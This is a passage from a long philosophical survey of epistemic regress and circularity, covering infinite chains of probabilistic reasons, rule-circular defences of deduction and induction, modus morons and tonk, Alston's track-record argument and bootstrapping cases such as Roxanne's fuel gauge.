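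The two numbers need not be the same at every step. The effect disappears only if *a* approaches 1 and *b* approaches 0 very quickly along the chain, so that each belief and its reason come close to implying each other. In one of the book's examples, the ground makes a difference of more than one half however long the chain is. A chain of strict implications, like the one about unicorns, is also an exception, so the result does not support it.

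### Where the probability comes from

The calculation refutes Lewis's argument. An endless chain can give its first belief a definite probability well above zero, and we don't need to know how probable the ground is, or whether there is one.

It also helps with Bergmann's objection. A person who knows *a* and *b* can work out in advance how much difference the reasons beyond the tenth could make. In the table's example, the difference is less than 0.03. If that is small enough for her purposes, she has a good reason to stop there, without claiming that the tenth reason is certain or needs no support. This is better than stopping wherever the conversation ends, but it works only if she already has justified values for *a* and *b*.

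The value 2/3 depends heavily on *b*, the probability that a belief is true when its reason is false. If *b* is zero, the formula gives zero, as Lewis said. Dennis Dieks has suggested that Lewis may have been thinking only of chains in which *b* is zero, though Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that Lewis never said so when Reichenbach pressed him. A belief clearly does not inherit its final probability from the reasons behind it. Every belief in the endless chain, including the reasons, has the same probability of 2/3. The formula gives the proportion of such beliefs that we should expect to be true if we know only how often a belief is true when its reason is true and when its reason is false. If we then learned that A₁ was true, the probability of A₀ would rise to 0.9.

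This makes it doubtful that the calculation vindicates Klein. Jeremy Gwiazda objected that computing the limit of a series is not the same as giving an infinite number of reasons, and the formula does seem to bypass the reasons. Infinitists often say that a belief becomes better justified as its chain of reasons gets longer. In the table, however, a longer chain lowers the probability of the first belief whenever the ground is certain. Atkinson and Peijnenburg therefore reinterpret the claim to mean that a longer chain brings the probability closer to its final value. They also do not equate justification with probability. They hold that a reason must raise the probability of what it justifies, but that raising it is not enough for justification.

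Foundationalists can accept the mathematics and still ask how we know *a* and *b*. The same formula would work in a fairy tale in which mothers pass on to their daughters the power to turn princes into frogs. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that Barbara's figures come from experiments on many batches of bacteria, while those in the fairy tale come only from the story. They deny that this restores foundationalism, because the figures give only the probability that a bacterium has the trait if its mother has it or lacks it, and never establish that any bacterium has it. But foundationalists need not insist that every foundation be a belief about a particular thing, and *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* argues that their view is consistent with infinitely many conditional probabilities justifying an unconditional one.

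Atkinson and Peijnenburg add that we can also question the conditional probabilities and support them with further chains. Each of these chains has its own values of *a* and *b*, and a biologist who gets those by counting bacteria has to assume that unexamined bacteria resemble the ones she has examined.

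## Defending logic by logic and induction by induction

Atkinson and Peijnenburg's biologist wants to learn how often bacteria inherit a trait. She needs an inductive rule to generalize from the bacteria she has examined to the rest, and deductive rules to calculate with the result. Any argument that these rules are good will itself follow some rule. Rationalists and empiricists both rely on induction and deduction, so both have to explain what entitles them to use them.

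### A rule is not one more premise

One idea is to write the rule down and add it to the premises. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the comic dialogue that Quine cited against truth by convention, shows why this fails. The Tortoise dictates two steps from Euclid and their conclusion:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
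- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B and challenges Achilles to make it accept Z. It has not accepted that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept that too, and it agrees once he has written it in his notebook as C. But it still doesn't accept Z, because it has not accepted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. That becomes D, and the next such statement becomes E. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one.

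In Lewis Carroll's dialogue, the Tortoise accepts every premise Achilles offers and never draws the conclusion. Drawing a conclusion means acting in accordance with a rule, and believing something about the rule can't replace that act. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a collection of essays named after the dialogue, that over 120 years of discussion have produced no accepted resolution. But it is hard to avoid the consequence that if people had to justify a belief about a rule before they could reasonably use the rule, nobody could reasonably infer anything.

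Saul Kripke reached a related conclusion in lectures in the 1970s. Suppose Harry has never inferred an instance from a general statement, and we tell him that every general statement implies each of its instances. He may believe us, but to apply this to "All ravens are black" he would have to make the kind of inference he doesn't make. Philosophers call this the adoption problem. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, discuss it together with Quine's view that logic is no different from empirical theory. They call that view "shocking" because it implies that modus ponens could be refuted. Quine's view is less plausible if nobody could adopt such rules the way scientists adopt a theory. But the argument concerns how we come to have a rule, and doesn't show that the rule is correct.

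### Mill and Black on learning from success

With induction, an extra premise does make a difference. In *The Problem of Induction*, the American philosopher Wesley Salmon imagines someone who has drawn several black balls from an urn and found that they all taste of licorice. She infers that all the black balls in the urn taste of licorice, though she could be wrong. If we add the premise that any two balls in the urn with the same colour have the same flavour, the conclusion follows by deduction, but the new premise then needs support.

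John Stuart Mill thought that all inductions rest on the premise that the course of nature is uniform, and that we learn this premise from experience. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he calls it "itself an instance of induction", and one of the last we make, because nobody would have thought of it without first knowing many particular regularities. Mill held that it supports the earlier inductions only in the way that "All men are mortal" supports "The Duke of Wellington is mortal". The general statement does not help to prove the conclusion, in his view, though the conclusion can't be proved unless the statement is true. He added that the uniformity need only cover the subject in question, so astronomers could make inductions about planets even if the weather were pure chance.

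This is a sensible account of the order in which people learn things, but it doesn't answer Hume, since each of the early inductions already assumes that some part of nature is uniform. Mill was more interested in why some inductions are so much better than others. Chemists who have examined one sample of a new substance confidently describe all of it, while millions of recorded black crows would not outweigh one good witness to a grey crow. He wrote that whoever could explain this difference would have "solved the problem of induction".

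In the 1950s the philosopher Max Black tried to show that induction could support itself without a vicious circle. His rule was that if most of the As we have checked in many different circumstances were B, we may infer that the next A will probably be B. He then argued as follows.

1. In most of its examined uses with true premises, this rule has led to a true conclusion.
2. So, probably, it will lead to a true conclusion in its next use with true premises.

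Neither the conclusion nor the rule of inference is a premise of the inductive argument for induction, and Carroll's dialogue shows that the rule doesn't need to be. Salmon agreed that the argument is not circular in the usual way, but he still thought it was flawed and called it "rule-circular". He showed the flaw with a counter-inductive rule, which lets us infer that the next A will probably be B if most of the As we have checked were not.

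Suppose two forecasters work in a town where ninety of the last hundred days were dry. Ivy uses Black's rule and Colin uses the counter-inductive one. They make forecasts for ten more days, and it rains on two of those days.

| | Ivy (Black's rule) | Colin (counter-induction) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for each of the ten days | Dry | Wet |
| Correct forecasts | 8 | 2 |
| What the rule implies about itself | It has mostly succeeded, so it will probably succeed next time | It has mostly failed, so it will probably succeed next time |
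| Forecast for the eleventh day | Dry | Wet |

Both describe their records accurately, and each infers by their own rule that the rule will work on the eleventh day. They cannot both be right. Ivy can point out that Colin was wrong eight times, but he counts each failure as evidence for his rule and becomes more confident in it.

The fact that the record might have turned out badly for Ivy's rule does not help her argument, because Colin's ran the same risk. If it had rained on eight of the ten days, Ivy would have been right only twice, and her rule would have implied that it would probably fail next time. Colin would have been right eight times, and his rule would have implied the same about itself. Given the actual record, though, each rule supports itself.

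Black replied that we have independent reasons to reject counter-induction. It is self-defeating, because once it started to work well its users would have to expect it to fail. Salmon accepted this but asked what we should have said if nobody had noticed the flaw. Black also conceded that his argument would not move anyone who doubted all induction. He meant it to raise our confidence in a rule we already trust to some degree, but Salmon thought Black had not shown how we get that initial trust. A crystal gazer can raise his confidence in the same way, by looking into the ball to find out whether crystal gazing works, and he may also see there that science is in for "a very bad run of luck".

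In 1984, Van Cleve proposed a source for the initial trust. On a reliabilist view, if induction is reliable, the beliefs it produces are justified, including the belief that it is reliable, which a person can infer from her past successes. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, objects that her past record is probably poor, because untrained people see patterns in chance events and credit useless remedies with their recoveries. Van Cleve could answer by restricting the argument to careful inductions. But he shows only what follows if induction is reliable. His reply to Arnauld had the same limit, since it showed only what follows if clear perception makes us certain. Colin can likewise say that if counter-induction is reliable, his own belief in it is justified.

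### An invalid rule that vouches for itself

Philosophers who discussed induction often assumed that deduction was easier to justify. Susan Haack argued in *The Justification of Deduction* (1976) that deduction faces the same problem. Huber compares the two in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*. Justifying either one by its own kind of argument would be circular. A deductive argument for induction would prove too much, because it would show that induction never fails, and an inductive argument for deduction would prove too little, because it would show only that deduction usually works.

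Haack's example of an invalid rule is one she named modus morons, which allows us to infer "A" from "B" and "if A then B". By this rule we could infer that it is raining because the street is wet and the street is wet if it is raining, even though someone has just washed the street. Varzi, in *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic*, a review of her book of that name, gives her defence of the rule:

1. Suppose that "B" and "if A then B" are both true.
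2. Since "if A then B" is true, it is true if "B" is true.
3. By the truth table for "if", if "A" is true, then "if A then B" is true if "B" is true.
4. So "A" is true.

Lines 2 and 3 are correct. If we call line 2 X, line 3 has the form "if 'A' is true, then X", and line 4 follows from the two by modus morons. We want to object that this last step is invalid, but we don't object when the usual defence of modus ponens ends with a step of modus ponens. Haack complains that such arguments don't distinguish good rules from bad ones, because a bad rule can be defended this way as easily as a good one.

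The British philosopher Michael Dummett had published a paper with the same title in 1973. He distinguished arguments meant to persuade from arguments meant to explain. He thought an argument for induction has to persuade, because there is a real question whether induction is justified. Almost everyone already accepts deduction, so an argument for it is meant to explain how it works, and may use deduction to do so. According to *To Explain Deduction* (2017), the deepest task for Dummett was to explain how deduction can be both legitimate and useful. This is difficult because a deduction seems legitimate only if the premises already contain the conclusion, and useful only if the conclusion tells us something new.

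Haack answered in 1982 that the distinction between persuading and explaining does not help. If we needed no persuading about whatever we already accept, every universally accepted belief would be justified. And if a circular argument could explain why modus ponens is valid, a circular argument could also explain why modus morons is valid.

This second charge is weaker than it looks, because modus morons conflicts with the way we ordinarily establish statements with "if". If we can derive B from the assumption A, we may assert "if A then B". We can derive "if it is raining, it is raining" from any assumption, including that the moon is made of cheese. So we may assert "if the moon is made of cheese, then if it is raining, it is raining". The second part is true, so modus morons lets us infer that the moon is made of cheese. Someone who uses both rules can prove anything, including that modus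 morons is invalid.

When critics worked out such results in 2016, Haack agreed that modus morons would wreak havoc in any logical system, and said she had never imagined that it was a good rule. The derivation uses logic, but only rules that a defender of modus morons accepts, unless they give up the ordinary way of establishing "if" statements. If they do give it up, it is doubtful that they mean what we mean by "if".

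### Rules that come with the word "if"

Paul Boghossian based a defence of rule-circular arguments on this connection with meaning in "Knowledge of Logic" (2000) and "Blind Reasoning" (2003). His argument is roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can have beliefs of the form "if A then B" without being disposed to reason by modus ponens.
2. So nobody could first have such beliefs and then wait for a justification before starting to use the rule.
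3. So people are entitled to use modus ponens without first justifying a belief that it is valid.
4. Once they use it, they can argue from the truth table that it is valid, and so become justified in believing that as well.

Modus morons is not part of what "if" means, so its users have no such entitlement and its rule-circular defence justifies nothing. *Knowledge of Validity* points out that people who defend rule-circular arguments think these arguments let those of us who already use modus ponens justify a belief about our own rules. They do not offer the arguments to sceptics who refuse to use it.

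We are not justified in using a rule just because it never leads from truth to falsehood. A rule that let us infer Fermat's last theorem from any premise would never do so, because the theorem is true, but a child who used the rule before anyone had proved the theorem would have had no reason to believe it. Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, find it unsatisfactory to say that modus ponens is simply basic, since justifications have to end somewhere. People can have bad basic rules, so we need to know what makes a basic rule a good one, which Boghossian explains by appeal to meaning.

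Florian Demont objects that being entitled to infer by a rule is worthless unless a person can also justify the claim that the inference is valid. "Worthless" seems too strong, since small children learn a great deal by modus ponens before they have any idea of validity. An adult who wants to justify the claim can use step 4.

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior posed a more serious test by inventing a connective, "tonk", with two rules. From "A" we may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" we may infer "B". So we can go from "snow is white" to "snow is white tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from there to "the moon is made of cheese". If rules were justified whenever they gave a word its meaning, the rules for "tonk" would be justified.

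The usual reply is that no meaning fits both rules for "tonk". Suppose A is true and B is false. The first rule then preserves truth only if "A tonk B" is true, and the second only if it is false. The rules for "if" do not conflict in this way. We establish "if A then B" by deriving B from A, and modus ponens only lets us infer B once we have A. Logicians call this match between the rules harmony, and neither "tonk" nor modus morons has it.

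But a word can have a meaning and still carry a bad inference. Dummett's example was the old insult "Boche". People applied it to anyone German and inferred that anyone it applied to was cruel. Understanding the word gave them no right to infer cruelty from nationality. Boghossian replied that we can replace such a word with a cautious version, used only on condition that some property links being German to being cruel. We cannot do the same for "if", because we would need "if" to state the condition. He concluded that the ordinary, incautious use of "if" is legitimate. This explains why we have no alternative to reasoning with "if", but it is less clear why that should make the reasoning correct.

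### Can a competent speaker reject modus ponens?

Timothy Williamson, who debates Boghossian in their joint book *Debating the A Priori* (2020), denies step 1. One of his examples is the logician Vann McGee, who argued in 1985 that modus ponens has exceptions. Before the 1980 American presidential election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. McGee considered this argument:

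1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.

People had good reason to believe the first two statements but not the third, since Carter was the likely winner if Reagan lost. Most philosophers think McGee was wrong about modus ponens, but nobody thinks he failed to understand "if". Williamson concludes that understanding a word consists in taking part in a community's use of it, not in accepting any particular inference, so an expert with an eccentric theory can still understand it.

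Boghossian's defenders can reply that McGee still uses modus ponens in everyday reasoning, whatever his theory implies. His counterexamples all involve one "if" inside another, so a narrower rule for simple cases might still be part of the meaning of "if". Williamson answers that a theorist could train himself out of these everyday habits too and still talk with the rest of us. Different experts also dispute different rules, and he doubts there is any inference that every competent speaker must accept.

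Williamson's examples work best for individuals. It is harder to imagine a whole community that rejects simple cases of modus ponens and still means "if" by some word. So perhaps the rule belongs to the shared practice, but then we need to know why other people's habits should entitle anyone to infer. Boghossian has since given intuition a larger part in explaining a priori justification, which brings him closer to the rationalists. Moderate empiricists can't do this, so Williamson's objection is a bigger problem for them if it succeeds.

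### Induction without a rule

P. F. Strawson and others have argued that relying on induction is part of what it means to be rational, much as modus ponens might be part of what "if" means. But calling a method rational cannot make it succeed, and we can easily imagine familiar regularities suddenly breaking down. John Norton, a philosopher of science, tries to avoid the problem by denying that there is any universal rule of induction to defend. If some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, we may infer that all samples do, because samples of an element agree in their physical properties. We may not infer the same about wax, since "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton holds that a local fact of this kind justifies each good induction. His view also explains why Mill's chemists could rely on one sample.

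These facts need support too, and most of it is inductive, so the old problem seems to return. Norton replies that when we trace the support back, we find only ordinary science. For example, in a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, Hermann Helmholtz supported the conservation of energy by going through machines, springs, steam, chemical reactions and batteries, and each part of his case relied on earlier experiments. Einstein's equation E = mc² later connected energy with mass, so evidence for the conservation of either became evidence for the conservation of the other. Norton grants that this is a circle, but he thinks a circle is harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves a question undecided, as Salmon's example does.

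John Worrall and Tom Kelly asked how such a system could start, since someone who knows only particular facts has no general fact to support her first induction. Norton answers that she can adopt the fact she needs as a hypothesis, make the induction, and look for evidence for the hypothesis later. If she finds none, she has to give up the induction. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn objected that the supporting facts would have to become more and more general without end. Norton replies that support in science crosses back and forth between levels of generality instead of running upwards through them, so a broad law can rest on many narrower results from other fields.

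These are good answers to the objections, but Hume's question can be raised again in another form. Suppose there were a second science with the same records as ours, in which every law holds only until the end of this year, including the conservation of energy and the law that samples of an element have the same properties. Its parts support one another exactly as ours do, and it fits every observation made so far equally well. Norton says that when two theories compete, further evidence will favour one of them. In January it would, but someone who wants to know in December whether bread will nourish people next month can't wait for that evidence.

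Norton could reply that our laws, if true, support the conclusion about January's bread, and that he is studying this relation of support, not what anyone is entitled to believe. But those laws are true according to only one of the two sciences, and Hume wanted to know what entitles us to accept ours. Even if there is no universal rule of induction to defend, we still need a reason to expect the local facts to hold.

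### Why deduction is better placed

Huber suggests that deduction and induction can each justify the other. Every inference we have checked that follows classical logic has had a false premise or a true conclusion, so by induction they all do. And we can prove by deduction that a simple inductive rule will eventually settle on the true generalisations of the form "All Fs are G", provided that the relevant observations keep coming in. Huber sees no circle, because the two arguments have different aims. But the proof does not establish how long the rule will take to settle. It therefore gives us little assurance that modus ponens never fails, beyond the fact that we would drop that generalisation if we found a failure.

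Deduction is nevertheless easier to defend than induction, mainly because its bad rivals lead to contradictions. Anyone who reasons with "tonk", or with modus morons and the ordinary way of establishing "if" statements, can prove a contradiction by rules she accepts. But Colin can forecast rain for the rest of his life without contradicting himself. According to Salmon, this is because a valid deduction adds nothing to its premises, so it is inconsistent to accept them and deny the conclusion. As Hume saw, we can consistently expect the next loaf to differ from all the others.

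The advantage does not extend to every law of logic. Intuitionistic logic, which Dummett favoured, omits the law that either a statement or its denial is true. It is consistent if classical logic is, and its rules can be defended by the same kind of circular argument. So the circular defence supports modus ponens, which is a rule of both systems, more strongly than it supports classical logic as a whole.

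It also gives no proof to someone who doubts all deduction. But that person, like Reid's thorough sceptic, has no argument to offer, whereas someone who doubts induction can make most of Hume's argument using only deduction.

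## Whether a source of belief can show its own reliability

Good rules of inference are of little use without premises, and most of our premises about the world come from perception and memory. Thomas Reid thought it hopeless to use a faculty to prove its own reliability. In the 1980s William Alston took up Reid's question of whether we are right to trust our sources of belief. He agreed that we can't show they are reliable without relying on them, but held that an argument that relies on them can still be a good one.

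### Alston's track-record argument

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, counts a source as reliable if it tends to give true beliefs in the situations people normally meet. It does not have to work in a world run by a demon. The simplest way to show that sense perception is reliable is to check a sample of its results:

1. On Monday Ann looked out of the window and came to believe that there was a goldfinch outside, and there was.
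2. On Tuesday Ben looked up and came to believe that there was a tree in front of him, and there was.
3. The same held for 97% of the beliefs in a large and varied sample.
4. So sense perception is reliable.

Alston asks how we know that there was a goldfinch. We can look for ourselves or send a neighbour to look, but both are uses of perception. If we set up a camera, someone has to look at the photograph, and if a machine reads the photograph, someone has to look at the machine. Astronomers located Neptune by calculation before anyone had seen it, and a similarly exact science of birds might tell us where the goldfinch was. But that science would rest on past observations, and applying it would require present ones.

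Less direct arguments for the reliability of perception depend on perception too. People who trust their senses predict events, control them and agree with one another, which would be surprising if their senses misled them. But we have to look to find out whether a prediction came true, and listen to other people to find out whether they agree with us. Another argument is that if perception were unreliable, we could not have acquired a common language, and so could not have asked whether perception is reliable. Alston replies that, as far as anyone can tell by reasoning alone, people might have been born with a common language. We know that they have to learn it because we have observed them doing so.

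Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that same source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic. We can check memories against a diary, but we have to remember the results of those checks to draw a conclusion from them. Researchers can compare people's reports of pain with brain scans, but they learned which scans go with pain from such reports. And any argument that reasoning is reliable uses reasoning. Alston doesn't claim to have proved that these sources are basic, and he allows that an argument from purely a priori premises, like Descartes's, might yet show that perception is reliable.

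### Why a circular argument might still justify

The track-record argument is not premise-circular, because its premises are only about things like goldfinches and trees. But anyone who accepts them already trusts perception in practice. Alston thinks that whether this ruins the argument depends on what makes the premises justified. He suggests that a person is justified in believing that something is as it looks if she believes it because it looks that way and has no stronger reason against it. She does not also have to be justified in believing that perception is reliable. So Ann can be justified in believing there is a goldfinch outside before she has any opinion about perception in general. She can then collect many such beliefs and infer that perception is reliable. Van Cleve defended Descartes against the charge of circularity in much the same way.

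In his coherentist period, BonJour held that Ann does also need a justified belief that things are usually as they look. Alston answers with a regress. If the look of the goldfinch is not enough without that further belief, why are the two enough together, unless Ann is also justified in believing that this combination usually leads to truth? Adding that belief raises the same question about the larger combination. At some point a condition must justify a belief simply by being met, and Alston asks why this should not happen at the start. This is a good reply to a general demand for further beliefs, but it doesn't show that the way things look is the right place to stop.

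Alston admits that circularity limits what the argument can do. It can help someone who relies on her senses but wonders whether she has any good reason to, but it cannot convince someone who really distrusts them, since she will not accept the premises. It also cannot give anyone what Alston calls "fully reflective justification", which would require a person to show by argument that she is justified in every premise she uses, including the premises of those further arguments. To show that she was justified about the goldfinch, Ann has to cite the principle that looks justify beliefs. Alston thinks this principle is true only if perception is reliable, so she would have to use her conclusion as a premise. He compares justifying a belief to tying it down with a rope. We can secure any belief we like, but we cannot secure every rope at the same time. Alston thought in 1986 that this was a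 blow to philosophers' pride but gave no support to the familiar forms of scepticism.

By 1993 Alston was less satisfied, because a crystal gazer who saw in his ball that a ship had sunk could check this by consulting the ball again. If crystal gazing is reliable, by Alston's standards a record of such successes justifies the gazer in believing that it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Alston's remark that this is "to offer a stone instead of bread", since we wanted to distinguish sources that deserve trust from those that don't.

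These two claims look inconsistent, because Alston still held that the track-record argument can show that perception is reliable. The encyclopedia suggests that he used "show" sometimes to mean giving a good argument from justified premises and sometimes to mean convincing an audience. A circular argument can do the first without the second. This removes the inconsistency but probably not the worry. A person with nobody to convince may still want to know whether to believe her eyes or the ball, and she can't learn that from the two track records.

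### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Richard Fumerton drew a harsher conclusion in 1995. He said that using perception to justify trust in perception, or induction to justify trust in induction, is "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity". Reliabilism allows such arguments, as Van Cleve's defence of induction showed, and Fumerton took this as a strong reason to reject the theory.

A reliabilist might answer that such arguments only seem bad because we imagine offering them to a doubter. Jonathan Vogel's 2000 example involves no doubter. Roxanne's car has a very reliable fuel gauge. She believes what it indicates but has never checked whether it is reliable. One day she decides to find out, and proceeds as follows.

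1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full".
2. Going by the gauge, she believes that the tank is full.
3. She puts the two beliefs together and concludes that the gauge is right on this occasion.
4. She does the same thing on nine more days, with various readings.
5. She infers that the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne uses her eyesight, the gauge, simple logic and induction, all of which are reliable. So reliabilists seem to have to say she now knows her gauge is reliable, although she has never checked it against anything else. Vogel calls this procedure bootstrapping and thinks a theory that allows it must be wrong.

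Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem is much wider, affecting every theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable. This includes theories on which evidence, not reliability, makes a belief knowledge. In one of his examples, a father and son are buying a red table, and the boy worries that it may be a white table under red lights. The father tells him not to worry, because the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. If the father can know that the table is red just by its looking red, it is hard to say what is wrong with his reasoning. But it seems far too easy a way to rule out misleading lighting.

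### Tests that could not have failed

If Roxanne's gauge had been broken, with its needle stuck at "full", she would still have believed on each of the ten days that the tank was full and counted another success. Michael Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls such a procedure a "no-lose investigation", because it might support its conclusion but could never count against it, and suggests that no theory of justification should allow one.

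Suppose Roxanne starts with even odds that her fuel gauge is good, and that a bad gauge is right about half the time. She dips a measuring stick into the tank on each of ten days, and it always agrees with the gauge. This is almost certain if the gauge is good and has only about a 1 in 1,024 chance if it is bad, so the odds that the gauge is good rise to about 1,024 to 1. But if she takes the fuel level from the gauge itself, her belief about the level is certain to match the reading whether the gauge is good or bad, so the odds stay even.

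The same idea appears in a theory of knowledge that Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick defended, on which you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false. Roxanne fails this condition, but so do many people who clearly know things by induction, as Vogel pointed out in 1987. If you left ice cubes in the sun hours ago, you know that they have melted, but you would still believe this if they somehow had not. So the condition is too strict as a general account of knowledge, even if it gives the right answer about the gauge.

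Perception is better placed than the gauge, because perception's record could have been bad. Alvin Goldman observes that if our eyesight went wrong at random, we would get many inconsistent beliefs and would notice. Sight might also have conflicted regularly with touch, or one person's reports with another's. Reason is in a similar position, since Russell's paradox showed that principles that seem obvious can contradict each other. But these conflicts would not reveal a source that misled us in a systematic and consistent way. A test also needs more than the possibility of failure to show that a source is reliable, since Colin's test of counter-induction might have failed too.

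Reliabilists could therefore keep their theory and rule out only the worst cases of bootstrapping. The philosopher of science Clark Glymour, who studied how scientists use one part of a theory to test another, required that the data could have counted against the hypothesis. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) draws on an older discussion in the philosophy of science to argue that modest restrictions on this type of reasoning are enough to protect reliabilism from the charge that it makes knowledge too easy. This seems right about Roxanne, but her beliefs all come from reliable processes, so a reliabilist who denies that she is justified has to admit that something besides the reliability of each process matters.

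### Easy knowledge or none

The obvious remedy is to require that we know a source is reliable before it can give us any knowledge. Cohen's own principle requires that we know the source is reliable, but not that we know this first. A coherentist can accept Cohen's principle by holding that once a driver's beliefs fit together well enough, she comes to know at the same time how much fuel she has and that her gauge is reliable. Van Cleve objected in 2003 that this makes knowledge no harder to get, since she could go through the same steps as before.

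If we must know that a source is reliable before we can gain knowledge from it, the problem of the criterion returns. We could check a source only by using another that we had already checked, so we could never begin.

One reply is that we know directly that our faculties are reliable, without inferring it from anything. Reid thought that we know such first principles by common sense. But if common sense is a source of belief, the same rule requires us to know already that it is reliable before we can use it to learn that it is, which is impossible. If we drop the word "already" from the rule, we can use common sense to establish its own reliability and that of our other faculties in one step. This is even easier than what Roxanne did, and the encyclopedia compares it to trusting a guru because he says he is reliable, without even examining a sample of his sayings.

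Van Cleve concluded that we must choose between easy knowledge and no knowledge, and he chose easy knowledge. His argument is strong against a rule that covers every source, but perhaps not every source needs the same rule. Roxanne can check her gauge with a measuring stick and her eyes, but nobody can check eyesight as a whole without using it. So we could require prior evidence of reliability for gauges and exempt basic sources such as eyesight. This would block Roxanne's argument without making all knowledge impossible. We would still need a reason for the exemption, and the fact that we would know nothing without it does not show that the exempted sources are reliable.

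Roderick Chisholm's method of starting from particular cases seems to support the exemption. We plainly know that there is a tree outside, and Roxanne plainly does not know that her gauge is reliable, so we should look for a theory that gives both results. Most people in the debate argue this way, including Vogel and Cohen. But the method does not explain why the cases differ, and a crystal gazer could use it too, starting from all the ships he thinks he knows have sunk. Chisholm could reply only that those are not cases of knowledge.

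Ernest Sosa tried to accommodate both sides by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. "Animal knowledge" is true belief from a reliable source, and it requires no opinion about the source. "Reflective knowledge" also requires a coherent view of one's own sources and why they are reliable. A source gives you reflective knowledge only if you know it to be reliable, as Cohen wanted. But Roxanne can get animal knowledge of her gauge's reliability by bootstrapping, and adding that belief to her others seems to give her much of what reflective knowledge requires. Sosa can say that a coherent view should include more, such as an idea of how gauges work and when they fail. That would make reflective knowledge harder to get, but Roxanne could still get animal knowledge too easily.

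Barry Stroud had a different complaint about theories like Sosa's. Philosophers want to understand how people know anything about the world at all. Someone who accepts such a theory can say that if it is true and she reached it reliably, then she knows it is true and understands how human knowledge is possible. But she has to add that if it is false, she does not, and Stroud thinks she will be left wondering whether it is true. A follower of Descartes is in the same position, since he can say that if God guarantees his clear perceptions, he knows that God does.

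Sosa's defenders can reply that a believer can conclude more than that she knows if her senses are reliable. She believes that they are reliable and has evidence for it, so she can conclude that she knows. In *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, Sosna (2021) distinguishes satisfying a principle of justification from discharging it. A belief satisfies a principle if it meets the principle's condition, and a person discharges the principle only when she also ascertains that her belief meets that condition. Stroud wants us to discharge our principles, but Sosa's theory requires only that our beliefs satisfy them. Stroud would accept only an explanation that starts without relying on any of our sources of belief, and Alston's argument suggests that nobody can give one. So Stroud is right that Sosa's theory lacks such an explanation, but every other theory of knowledge lacks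 one too.

Sosna adds a dilemma for anyone who defends circular arguments. If justification for the premises requires very little, either the crystal gazer's argument is as good as ours or knowledge that a source is reliable becomes trivial. If it requires evidence that the source is reliable, the arguments become premise-circular. Sosna concludes that some of our justification must come from something other than evidence.

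### Circles that begin in doubt

Michael Bergmann, in work from 2004 and 2006, tried to distinguish harmful circularity from harmless circularity. If Ann doubts her colour vision, or ought to, she loses her justification for trusting any particular colour judgement, so she cannot use those judgements to remove the doubt. If she has no such doubt and ought not to have one, her colour judgements keep their justification, and she can use them to learn that her colour vision is good. This explains why a circular argument does not help against a sceptic but may still teach something to a person who has never doubted the source. It does not explain why Roxanne, who has no doubts about her gauge, still seems to learn nothing.

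Real disagreement also challenges the distinction. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, describe two women looking at a lake. Susan believes what she seems to see. Whenever Sally seems to see something, she believes it is not there and that she is in a simulation that makes it appear to be. She always acts as if it were there, so she gets along perfectly well. Each can give a track-record argument for her own way of forming beliefs. When Susan notices this, she becomes less confident that her eyes are reliable, and Lynch and Silva think nobody could blame her.

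Lynch and Silva argue that this is a problem for Alston. If his view is right, Susan's track-record argument still justifies her trust in her eyes, and since she has read Alston, she justifiably believes that it does. She is then suspending judgement about something she believes she has good reason to accept, which Lynch and Silva think no one can do blamelessly. Either circular arguments stop justifying their conclusions in disagreements as deep as this one, or they never justified them, and Lynch and Silva find it hard to see why a disagreement should make the difference. Alston's defenders might question whether Susan keeps her belief that she is justified. On Alston's view, she was justified in believing the premises of her argument only if her eyes are reliable, so when she suspends judgement about her eyes, she should also suspend judgement about whether she was justified.

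Lynch and Silva's other, more practical point is that to persuade someone rationally, we have to give her reasons that she can recognise as reasons by her own principles, and Susan has none to give Sally. People who live together sometimes have to base decisions on disputed ways of finding things out, so it matters whether they can defend those ways to one another.

### Trust without evidence

In his last notebooks, published as *On Certainty* in 1969, Ludwig Wittgenstein argues that whenever we ask a question or doubt something, we leave other things out of doubt. A chemist testing a sample does not wonder whether her eyes work. Wittgenstein compares such things to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." On his view we neither know nor justify them, because we can know or justify something only when they are already in place. He may have thought that hinge sentences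 state no facts, and so are neither true nor false. That is hard to believe of "Sense perception is reliable", which seems to be a claim that could be false.

In 2004, Crispin Wright kept the hinges but treated them as true or false. He agrees with the sceptic that we can't be justified in our perceptual beliefs unless we are already justified in trusting perception. But he thinks we have a default right to this trust, which he calls an entitlement, and don't need evidence to earn it. Roughly, an inquirer is entitled to take a presupposition of her inquiry for granted if she has no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure. The regress that stopped Reid does not arise, because an entitlement does not come from a source whose reliability we would have to know first.

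This account distinguishes cases that the track-record argument treated alike. Roxanne is not entitled to trust her gauge, since she could check it with her eyes, which are more secure. Most people are not entitled to trust crystal gazing either, since they have good reason to think it is unreliable. But according to the encyclopedia, Wright does not quite explain what is wrong with circular arguments. If we are entitled to trust our senses, it seems we could then use the track-record argument to gain evidence that they are reliable.

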